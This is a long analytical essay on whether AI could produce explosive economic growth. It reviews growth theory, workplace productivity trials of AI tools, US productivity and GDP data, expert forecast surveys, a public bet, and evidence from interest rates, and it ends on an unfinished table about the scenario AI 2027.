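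AI systems could restore the feedback loop between ideas and output. If they can replace people in both production and research, new ideas raise output, and the economy can use the extra output to build more AI systems, which produce still more ideas. Electricity and computers did not have this effect because they did not replace the people who come up with ideas.

### What the old data can support

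In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones considers growth of 30 percent very unlikely. Jones notes that data from before the nineteenth century are poor, but accepts that growth must have accelerated. People cannot survive below some minimum income, and US income per person is now about 100 times that minimum. At 2 percent a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 230 years, so growth must have been much slower through most of history.

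This argument shows that growth accelerated, but not how. Growth may have risen gradually for thousands of years, or it may have stayed near zero until a single jump in the nineteenth century, in which case there is no trend to extend.

Jones also objects to measuring the acceleration as a ratio, because the ratio depends heavily on the old data. A rise from 0.3 to 3 percent is tenfold, but if the earlier rate was 0.03 percent, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In all three cases, growth rose by about 3 percentage points. No one has observed a rise of 30 points.

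Davidson replies that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to wrongly dismiss growth of 3 percent. He also suggests counting only growth rates that societies sustained while output doubled several times, which excludes ratios based on a rate close to zero. He concedes that the uncertainty about ancient growth makes him less inclined to rely on the tenfold ratio. His reply is a good reason not to dismiss growth of 30 percent, but it provides no evidence that growth will reach that rate.

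Jones also objects that 25 years of 30 percent growth would make people about 700 times as rich, a larger increase than the one from bare survival to modern America. Davidson answers that some people already spend more than $1 million a year. If everyone lived as they do, average world income would be about 100 times its present level, which growth of 30 percent a year would reach in 18 years. This shows what people could buy, but it doesn't address Jones's objection that producing all this would be difficult, since replacing equipment so often would be hard and the owners of the old equipment would resist. Some services also don't improve with more machines. Self-driving cars save the driver's time, but adding more of them doesn't shorten the journey and may lengthen it.

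Economist Matt Clancy, who debates Besiroglu in Asterisk, explains the steady growth since 1880 without relying on the population loop. In his example, machines take over 1 percent of research tasks each year, which frees 1 percent of researchers to help with the rest. If each remaining task also becomes 1 percent harder every year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays constant. Growth then accelerates only if automation speeds up a great deal or covers every task. Besiroglu agrees that explosive growth most likely needs one or the other.

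The long record therefore supports the claim that growth could accelerate sharply if AI can replace people in production and research, but it can't show when AI will be able to do that. For the near future, Davidson himself puts more weight on the 2 percent trend, because the data behind it are more recent and more reliable. Forecasts for the next few years need evidence about how much work AI can already save.

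### Trials of AI at work

In an online experiment, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and reports, and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those who could use it took 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work 18 percent higher. The tasks favoured AI because they took less than an hour and needed no knowledge of a particular company.

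Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied a software company that introduced an AI tool in stages to suggest replies to its customer service staff during chats. They compared the work of 5,172 staff before and after the tool was introduced and found that it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent. New and less skilled staff gained the most, while the most experienced gained little and the quality of their work fell slightly.

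Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined three experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, that randomly gave some of the 4,867 participating software developers access to a coding assistant. Developers with access completed 26 percent more tasks, though the true effect could plausibly be as low as 6 percent or as high as 46 percent.

METR, the organisation that measures how long a coding task AI can complete, found the opposite in a trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects they had contributed to for years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI allowed, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 percent. Beforehand they had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they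 still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

These developers knew their projects so well that AI added little to what they knew, and they spent time checking and correcting its output. The result is a poor guide to current tools or to programmers working on unfamiliar projects. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured times matters more, because much of the evidence from firms consists of people's own estimates.

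METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and 57 developers, and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). The ten developers returning from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones about 4 percent less. Neither estimate clearly differs from zero. METR also considers them unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the trial probably underestimates how much time AI saves.

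The table converts these results into the log savings that growth models use. A positive number means that AI saved time.

| Study | Measured result with AI | Log saving |
|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 40% less time | 0.51 |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 15% more problems solved per hour | 0.14 |
| Cui and colleagues | 26% more tasks completed | 0.23 |
| METR, first trial | 19% more time | −0.17 |
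| METR, second trial, returning developers | 18% less time | 0.20 |
| METR, second trial, new developers | 4% less time | 0.04 |

The 0.30 to 0.45 that Korinek and colleagues use for 2026 is therefore higher than most of these results. That is reasonable, since AI has improved and their range covers only work done with it. The trials in customer service and software measure the average effect of having access to AI, including on tasks people did without it. A model that multiplies this average by the share of work done with AI adjusts twice for the tasks done without it.

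### Why estimates from Claude conversations are higher

Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic (2025) estimated time savings from 100,000 conversations with Claude. They had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a skilled person without AI, and compared this with the time it took with Claude's help. The typical saving was about 80 percent. This means a task took a fifth of the time, a log saving of ln 5, or 1.6, which is about four times the values from trials.

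Much of the difference comes from work done outside the conversation. Suppose a report takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it, a saving of 80 percent. If the employee then spends 45 minutes checking the figures and fitting the text to the company's needs, the total is 63 minutes. The log saving falls from 1.6 to 0.36, which is within the range that Korinek and colleagues take from trials. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that conversations don't show this extra time.

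People also use Claude for tasks they expect it to do well. If an employee saves 80 percent of the time on a fifth of the work and nothing on the rest, the saving on the whole job is only 16 percent, or 0.17 in logs. Nobody timed the same tasks without AI, so the estimate depends on Claude's judgement of how long they would have taken.

Tamkin and McCrory's savings would raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year if AI spread widely, but Anthropic lowered that estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points in early 2026, according to the Canadian bank BMO. The main change was an allowance for tasks that Claude does not complete successfully. The 1.6 figure is best read as an upper limit on what today's AI saves, which firms would approach only if its work rarely needed checking.

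### How close AI is to finished work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested how much correction AI's work still needs. It gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, averaged 65 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

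In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any plan to have AI check AI. But two Claude models matched a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

How much labour AI saves with a score of 82 percent depends on how easy its faults are to find. If an employee has to redo the analysis to find them, the saving may be small, but it may be large if they are obvious. The test covers one small organisation with demanding standards, and many firms would accept less polished work. But it shows why models can reach top scores on benchmarks while firms still need people to finish the job. It also suggests that savings could jump once AI's work is good enough to use unchecked, because firms would no longer spend time checking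 it.

### From a saved hour to GDP

Even a real saving on one task translates into a much smaller gain in GDP. For example, suppose a programmer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and an AI tool cuts that time by 30 percent. The other numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Step | Hours saved per week | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves 30% of 12 hours of coding | 3.6 | 9% |
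| The programmer uses it for only half of the coding | 1.8 | 4.5% |
| Checking and correcting the code takes 0.6 hours | 1.2 | 3% |
| Half of the freed time leads to more finished software | 0.6 | 1.5% |

The last step depends on the rest of the company, because extra code waits in a queue if colleagues can't review and test it. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve economists (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), gives this as one reason gains in experiments may not add up to gains for a firm.

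If every worker in the country became 1.5 percent more productive, output would rise by about 0.9 percent at a labour share of 60 percent. Spread over three years, that would add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. If only programmers became more productive, and their pay made up 1 percent of GDP, output would rise by 0.015 percent.

Better AI could increase the gains at several of these steps at once. An agent that writes, tests and documents code covers more of the week's work, needs less checking and takes over tasks from colleagues who were delaying the work. If the tool saved 60 percent of the time on 24 hours of work, and the programmer used it for all of that work and lost no time to checking or queues, the gain would be 36 percent of the week, 24 times as much. Modest trial results from 2023 or 2025 therefore can't rule out large effects later.

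A survey of executives at US firms for the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond also suggests that gains from AI are real but small so far (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Work*). AI use was widespread but shallow. Executives reported higher productivity and expected more, especially in finance and highly skilled services, but the measured gains were smaller than the gains they perceived, much as in METR's first trial. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than cost cuts. Trials that time existing tasks miss such gains, so they can understate AI's value to a firm as well as overstate it.

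### The investment boom in the accounts

AI's clearest effect on the US economy is the construction of data centres. In a Federal Reserve paper covering evidence up to about June 2026, Carollo and colleagues find that investment in these buildings and their equipment has risen sharply. Companies that develop AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. AI-related demand has also pushed up the prices of memory chips and some other inputs, enough to raise overall inflation.

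The AI investment boom adds less to GDP than companies spend, because GDP counts only what the country produces. If a company spends $100 billion on servers and $70 billion of that pays for imports, the purchase adds $30 billion to US output. After adjusting for imports, Soto and colleagues find that software, data centres and computing equipment still contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 through early 2026, though the amount varied widely from quarter to quarter.

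None of this shows that AI makes the rest of the economy more productive. In the high-growth scenarios, the firms that use AI also have to produce more with the same labour.

### Why productivity picked up

US productivity has grown faster since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Sandy Batten dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and reports average growth of 2.7 percent a year from then to the third quarter of 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports 1.5 percent a year for the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019.

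Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, and attribute the pickup mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. The timing supports them, because productivity was already accelerating in early 2023, when very few firms used AI. The inputs that Korinek and colleagues use for mid-2026 also imply a total TFP gain of 0.3 percent since AI began to spread, while the pickup of 1.2 points a year for almost three years adds up to more than 3 percent.

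Part of the pickup looks like a recovery from a weak period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts productivity growth over the whole business cycle since late 2019 at 2.0 percent a year, slightly below the average of 2.1 percent since 1947. If growth averaged 2.7 percent from 2023 on, it must have averaged only about 1.4 percent in the three years before.

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study, finds that a small set of industries accounts for most of the U.S. productivity gains since late 2022. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but AI use explains little of the change in overall productivity growth.

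Soto and colleagues compare industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity grows faster in the highly exposed information, finance and professional services industries than in construction or hospitality. But that gap has been fairly constant over time, and if AI were the cause, the gap should have widened as AI spread.

The latest figures do not show a boom either. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.9 percent in the quarter itself, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). It was up 2.1 percent from a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That matches the average since 1947, even though the share of firms using AI rose by about two-fifths during the year.

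Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports that the second estimate of GDP growth in that quarter was an annual rate of 4.3 percent, 0.9 points higher than the first. A forecast for fourth-quarter growth was 2.9 percent. The 0.9-point revision changes the level of output by only about 0.2 percent, so it barely affects productivity growth over a full year.

### The case that AI is already visible

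Brynjolfsson, by contrast, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the AI productivity take-off was finally visible (Fortune, 2026). New figures had cut the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. In 2024, the economy had added 1.46 million. If output kept growing while firms added so few jobs, each worker must have produced more.

Brynjolfsson argues more broadly that new technologies follow a J-curve, in which measured productivity dips or stagnates before it rises. Suppose a company with 100 employees moves five of them from serving customers to rebuilding its systems around AI. Its measured output falls by about 5 percent, although the five are creating something valuable. Once the new systems work, the company gets the gains. Weak productivity figures during the rebuilding would then reflect investment rather than failure. Brynjolfsson believes companies have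 started to see the gains.

Some industry data support him. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually does, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. One would expect AI to have its first large effects there. But a strong effect in one sector is compatible with a weak one overall. If AI raised productivity growth by 5 percentage points in an industry that makes up a twentieth of the economy, it would raise growth in the whole economy by only a quarter of a point.

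The jobs revision is weaker evidence than it sounds, because removing 403,000 jobs from about 159 million raises output per worker by only a quarter of a percent. Slow hiring can also have causes other than AI, and may even hold productivity back, as Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests. In the same Fortune article, the economist Torsten Slok sees no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation data, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms. He leaves open whether the effects will follow a J-curve and appear later.

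The J-curve is plausible, but it fits both weak and strong figures, so it can be tested only if its supporters say how long the weak phase should last. Brynjolfsson's position is harder to defend because he dates the harvest phase to 2025, and growth of 2.1 percent over the following year does not yet support that. He made a weaker claim when he told Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, that AI is creating "the potential to have massive productivity gains".

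Even if AI had caused the whole pickup since 2023, it would be adding about 1.2 points a year to productivity growth. That would refute Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points and support mid-range forecasts such as Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points, but it would still be far from double-digit growth. Brynjolfsson and the Federal Reserve economists disagree about whether AI's effect so far is small or moderate, and settling that would do little to show whether growth could later explode.

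### What would show a fast scenario in 2027 and 2028

Current figures don't help in choosing between the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios, because Korinek and colleagues start all three from the same estimate of AI use in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them comes after 2027. Readers can calculate the share of work done with AI in the years before 2030 from the paper's equations. The table's GDP growth rates for 2027 and 2028 are approximate, and assume that GDP rises in step with the formula for TFP.

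| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI, mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth during 2027 | 2.2% | about 3% | about 6% |
| GDP growth during 2028 | 2.3% | about 4% | about 11% |
| GDP growth during 2029 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

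If the extreme scenario were under way, GDP would start to show it during 2027, and growth in 2028 would be far outside recent US experience. Growth of 2 or 3 percent in 2028 would rule that scenario out, at least on its original dates. The modest and substantial scenarios are much harder to tell apart. They differ by about one percentage point in 2027, and ordinary booms, slumps and revisions can easily hide a gap of that size. GDP figures alone would probably not separate them until 2029 or 2030.

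The share of work done with AI would show earlier which scenario is happening. During 2027 it rises by about a third in the modest scenario, almost doubles in the substantial one and nearly triples in the extreme one. Surveys that record only whether a firm uses AI can't detect this. A regular survey of how many hours of work people do with AI, and how much work AI does on its own, would be more useful than a more precise adoption rate.

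Another early sign would be a widening productivity gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI, which Soto and colleagues recommend watching for. By the same equations, AI would add about 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth in cognitive work during 2027 in the modest scenario, 1.3 points in the substantial one and 5 points in the extreme one. The gap between whole industries would be smaller, because industries employ a mix of workers, such as office staff in hospitals and guards in banks. A gap of several points that lasted two years would still be hard to explain without AI, especially if the gains were largest in the firms that use AI most.

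Soto and colleagues also suggest tracking job openings, layoffs and the unemployment of young workers. Early studies find that AI affects young people more through slower hiring than through layoffs, so openings should fall first. In the extreme scenario, the number of people in cognitive jobs falls by more than a fifth between mid-2026 and 2030. A fall in hiring without faster productivity growth would point to a weak economy rather than an AI boom.

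*AI 2027* sets an earlier deadline. For its account of late 2027 to hold, job openings for programmers would have to collapse by that autumn, and the first official estimate of fourth-quarter growth, due in early 2028, would have to be extraordinarily high. The robot boom that follows should appear first in orders for machine tools, metals and electrical equipment, which double within months of full automation in Binder's model. If those orders are still growing at ordinary rates in late 2028, the economy is not following the scenario, however capable AI has become.

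## What economists, AI researchers, forecasters and markets expect

Until the GDP figures for 2027 and 2028 arrive, estimates of how likely a fast scenario is must rely partly on people's judgement. Karger and colleagues collected such judgements in an unusually detailed survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from think tanks and similar bodies), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public.

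The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of invited experts finished it. Two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which barely changed the results. However, people willing to spend that long on a survey may still differ from those who declined.

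### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Respondents divided 100 percent among three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
| Freelance software work | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
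| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Karger and colleagues also reminded respondents that the descriptions covered what AI could do, and that regulation, social habits or technical problems might delay its use.

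On average, economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61 percent chance. Yet the median economist expected the economy to grow 2.5 percent a year in both 2025–29 and 2045–49, barely above the 2.4 percent average for 2021–25. The median forecast for 2025–29 was still higher than eight of nine forecasts from government agencies, banks and other institutions.

The table gives each group's median growth forecasts. The ranges in brackets run from the median low estimate to the median high estimate. Respondents thought growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below their low estimate and a 10 percent chance of exceeding their high one.

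| | Average chance of rapid progress | Growth in 2025–29 | The same, if progress is rapid | Growth in 2045–49 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
| Public | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% (2.0–6.0) | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

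The AI experts disagreed with one another more than the economists did. Assuming rapid AI progress, half of the economists forecast annual growth between 3.0 and 4.5 percent for the late 2040s. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 3.1 to 10 percent, so a quarter of them expected growth of at least 10 percent. A quarter also saw at least a one-in-ten chance of growth of about 16 percent or more.

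### What the economists disagree about

To find out where the differences come from, Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts and divided the total variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, into four parts:

| Source of the spread in GDP growth | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
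| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Summaries of the survey often give a figure of about 5 percent, which combines the last two rows. Disagreement about AI's capabilities alone accounts for only 0.3 percent, compared with 16 to 19 percent for disagreement about growth at a given level of capability.

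Most economists expect growth to be similar in all three scenarios, so their overall forecasts depend little on which one they consider likely. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.3 percent with rapid progress and 2.3 percent without it, but one gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and the other 10 percent. Their overall forecasts would be 2.7 and 2.4 percent. If they instead agreed on the chance of rapid progress but one expected growth to be a percentage point higher in every scenario, their forecasts would differ by a full point.

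However, the calculation does not isolate disagreement about AI. Economists' growth forecasts within a scenario can also differ because they disagree about immigration, ageing or trade wars. About two-thirds of the 16.1 percent comes from the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists disagree more about the rapid scenario, where the published shares imply that their forecasts typically lie about 0.9 points from the average, compared with 0.5 points in the other two.

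Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10 percent to stop a few extreme answers from dominating, which removes much of the gap between ordinary forecasts and explosive ones. They acknowledge that two people who chose the same scenario may have pictured different AI systems. Their result is good evidence about why academic economists disagree with each other, but much weaker evidence about why they disagree with Leopold Aschenbrenner or Dario Amodei.

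### Did respondents take the rapid scenario at face value?

The other answers suggest that many economists pictured something milder than the description, or extremely slow adoption. For 2050, assuming rapid progress by 2030, the median economist expected:

- 55 percent of adults in the labour force, down from 62.6 percent in 2025
- unemployment of 6 percent
- business and analytical jobs at about a fifth of the labour force, as now
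- generative AI assisting with 62 percent of working hours.

On these numbers, people would still do more than a third of their work without generative AI 20 years after machines had surpassed them at most tasks. Respondents whose written explanations departed from the description mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. That change matters a great deal for growth because physical tasks are the most likely bottlenecks.

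Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have relied too heavily on past growth, because the survey displayed historical data prominently next to each question. The income forecasts fit that explanation. If AI progressed rapidly, the median economist expected the typical household to earn $100,000 in 2050, after inflation, compared with $80,610 in 2023. That is growth of 0.8 percent a year, in an economy forecast to more than double in size. Both forecasts could be right if most of the gains went to the rich, and economists did expect inequality to rise. But respondents would have given much the same answers if they had extended each chart separately.

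Another problem is that Karger and colleagues asked about growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49 but not in the 2030s, when a boom would be most likely. The first period falls mostly before rapid progress would have delivered its results. An economy that grew 15 percent a year for a decade and then slowed to 3.5 percent would match the median economist's answers on growth. The modest income forecast makes it unlikely that many economists had such a boom in mind, but this evidence is indirect.

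### Can human-level AI arrive soon without fast growth?

Before the survey results came out, Tom Cunningham had compared published forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, also points out that most academic forecasts assume AI will not improve. A low academic forecast and a high one from an AI company may therefore assume different AI capabilities, and someone who expects human-level AI within a few years cannot cite the low forecast as evidence for modest growth.

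The argument for faster growth is that with human-level AI, the supply of labour could grow through investment instead of births. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18 percent a year. Cunningham reports that in a faster version, with full automation in five years, output doubles every four years. Anyone who expects human-level AI soon but growth of 3 percent has to explain what would prevent faster growth.

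The most common explanation from economists in the survey was that firms take decades to make good use of a major technology, as they did with electricity, cars and personal computers. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, lower immigration and political conflict. One wrote that "Power plants and robots need to be built first." A few thought rapid progress could reduce output by causing unrest or a catastrophe.

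This reply is convincing for 2030 but much less so for the late 2040s, because 15 years is enough time to build power stations and replace most office software. By then, modest growth would have to be explained mainly by tasks that machines still cannot do, or that people do not want them to do. The rapid scenario allows for some of these tasks, because AI surpasses people at most tasks, not all. But as the weak-link calculations showed, automating most tasks would first make the economy several times larger, even if growth later slowed. That is hard to reconcile with a forecast of 3.5 percent growth and slightly higher household incomes.

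Other economists partly agree with Cunningham. In a working paper summarised by the online magazine ProMarket, Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron argue that modellers concentrate on what AI can do now and neglect how fast it spreads and how much of each job it could eventually do. Their own model, which is meant to account for both, does not forecast explosive growth. It predicts a long-run output gain of about $2 trillion and the loss of about 20 million American jobs.

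Cunningham and Karger may both be right about the forecasts they examined. The amount of automation in published models ranges from a few tasks to all of them, so assumptions about AI explain much of the difference between the models. Survey respondents still disagreed when those assumptions were held roughly constant.

### Forecasts after February 2026

A second group of experts answered a shorter version of the survey between 9 February and 2 March 2026. They belonged to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys specialists on AI every month. Karger and colleagues compare the median answers:

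| | Chance of rapid progress, main survey | Chance of rapid progress, panel | Growth in 2045–49 if progress is rapid, main survey | The same, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Public | 19% | 20% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

The panel also included 51 computer scientists, whose median growth forecast for the late 2040s was 5.5 percent, assuming rapid AI progress. Experts on the panel thought rapid progress more likely than respondents to the earlier survey did, perhaps because they answered later and had seen newer AI systems. The two groups were also different people, so comparing them cannot show that anyone changed their mind. Economists in both surveys expected overall growth of 2.5 percent in 2025–29.

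AI has since progressed quickly in cognitive work. In November, Levent Alpöge used Claude to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic says AI now does about a quarter of its research and development with only high-level supervision. These results should raise the chance of moderate or rapid progress, though the rapid scenario also requires robots that can work in any home or factory. But on Epoch AI's own research tasks, even the best models still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

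Better AI alone would not move the economists' growth forecast far. Weighting their median forecasts for 2025–29 by the probabilities they gave reproduces the overall figure:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5 percent

If they now ruled out slow progress and gave the other two scenarios equal chances, their growth forecast would be just under 3 percent. If they were certain of rapid progress, it would be 3.3 percent. They would have to change their minds about how AI affects the economy to forecast anything close to explosive growth. The evidence since February gives them little reason to do so yet, because US productivity grew only 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while AI improved quickly, although one year is a short test of a technology that firms are still learning to use.

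### A bet at four to one

In August 2026, William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet Ben Moll and Andrew Ho that output per person would grow 15 percent in a year by the end of 2033. MacAskill put up $10,000 and Albanie and Cohen $25,000 each, against $40,000 from Moll and $200,000 from Ho. MacAskill's side wins $240,000 if that growth occurs and loses $60,000 if it does not. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, which reports the bet, favors Moll's side.

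If each side only wants to make money, MacAskill's side must think the chance is above 20 percent, where both sides break even, and Moll's side must think it is below. Their estimates could be 25 and 15 percent, or 90 and 1, so the 20 percent is not a joint estimate. Ho supplied most of the money on the slow side, so the odds also reflect how much one investor was willing to risk.

Even the 20 percent break-even chance assumes that a dollar is worth the same in a boom as in an ordinary year. Someone the boom had made rich might value the winnings half as much, which would raise the break-even chance to 33 percent. It would fall to 11 percent for someone who had lost a job to AI and might value the winnings twice as much. People may also bet to draw attention to a question or to show that they are serious.

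The bet's terms are also strict. Moll and Ho would win even if growth ran at 10 percent a year from 2029 to 2033, which would be unprecedented for a rich country, or if a boom began in 2035. The bet is useful mainly because it fixes a measure and a date in advance. Five people's willingness to sign it is weak evidence about how likely fast growth is.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

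Bond prices combine the judgements of far more people, with far more money at stake. In their essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that investors who expected transformative AI soon would drive up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then demand a higher return. In the standard theory:

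real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction − an adjustment for uncertainty

The number γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra percentage point of expected growth adds about a point to the interest rate. The risk of extinction also raises rates, since people who may not survive have less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) shows that a high rate could mean investors expect either a boom or a disaster.

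Because rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low in 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong. The data provide some support for the link between growth and rates. Their later work finds that countries with higher expected and actual growth tend to have higher medium-term real rates, although earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or even negative relationship.

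How much rates should rise depends on how likely investors think a boom is. Suppose consumption might grow 15 percent a year for the next ten years and 2 percent after that, instead of 2 percent throughout. With γ at 1, the theory gives these effects:

| Chance of the boom | Rise in the ten-year real rate | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
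| 50% | 4.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 100% | 12 points | 4 points |

Real interest rates in 2026 have been far below the double digits that standard theory would predict if investors were sure of explosive growth, so on that theory investors as a group do not expect it. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded at the end of March, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet shown up in interest rates. But a 10 or 20 percent chance of explosive growth would be hard to detect, especially in 30-year rates, because many other things move them by half a point. For example, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that a Federal Reserve governor thought tariffs and other fiscal policies were pushing the economy's underlying real rate down strongly. Fed officials were also debating how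 AI would affect that rate.

### Why low rates may not mean low expectations

Studying how rates respond to AI news partly avoids this problem. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. The simple theory predicts that yields would rise if better AI made investors expect faster growth. Instead, long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

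Yields fell mainly around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. The fall remained when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three releases and when they adjusted for other economic news. Still, 30 releases are a small sample, and yields began to move before the release dates. In follow-up work, another economist found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

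Read through the standard theory, with γ at 2, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. It would be odd if good news about AI had either effect. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations that would let investors expect faster growth even as yields fall:

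- Shareholders gain from AI while many workers fear for their pay and save more in safe bonds.
- The gains go to wealthy households, which save a large part of their income.
- Faster growth improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer.

The first explanation can have a large effect. In a model summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. The investment firm PIMCO also thinks AI could lower real rates over the medium term by making people save more as a precaution, even if it eventually raises growth.

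These models weaken the original inference considerably. Low interest rates are good evidence that investors do not expect a boom that will soon make nearly everyone richer. But rates could stay low even if investors expected a boom whose gains went mostly to the owners of AI companies, because workers worried about their jobs would be eager to buy safe bonds even at low rates.

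## How growth assumptions change a scenario's plausibility and its policy lessons

Surveys and bond prices don't rule out an economic boom, but they don't show that one is likely. So it matters which of a scenario's events could still happen, and which policies would still make sense, if the economy grew only 2 or 3 percent a year.

### Which events need a boom

The events in *AI 2027* depend on the economy to very different degrees:

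| What the events need | Events |
|---|---|
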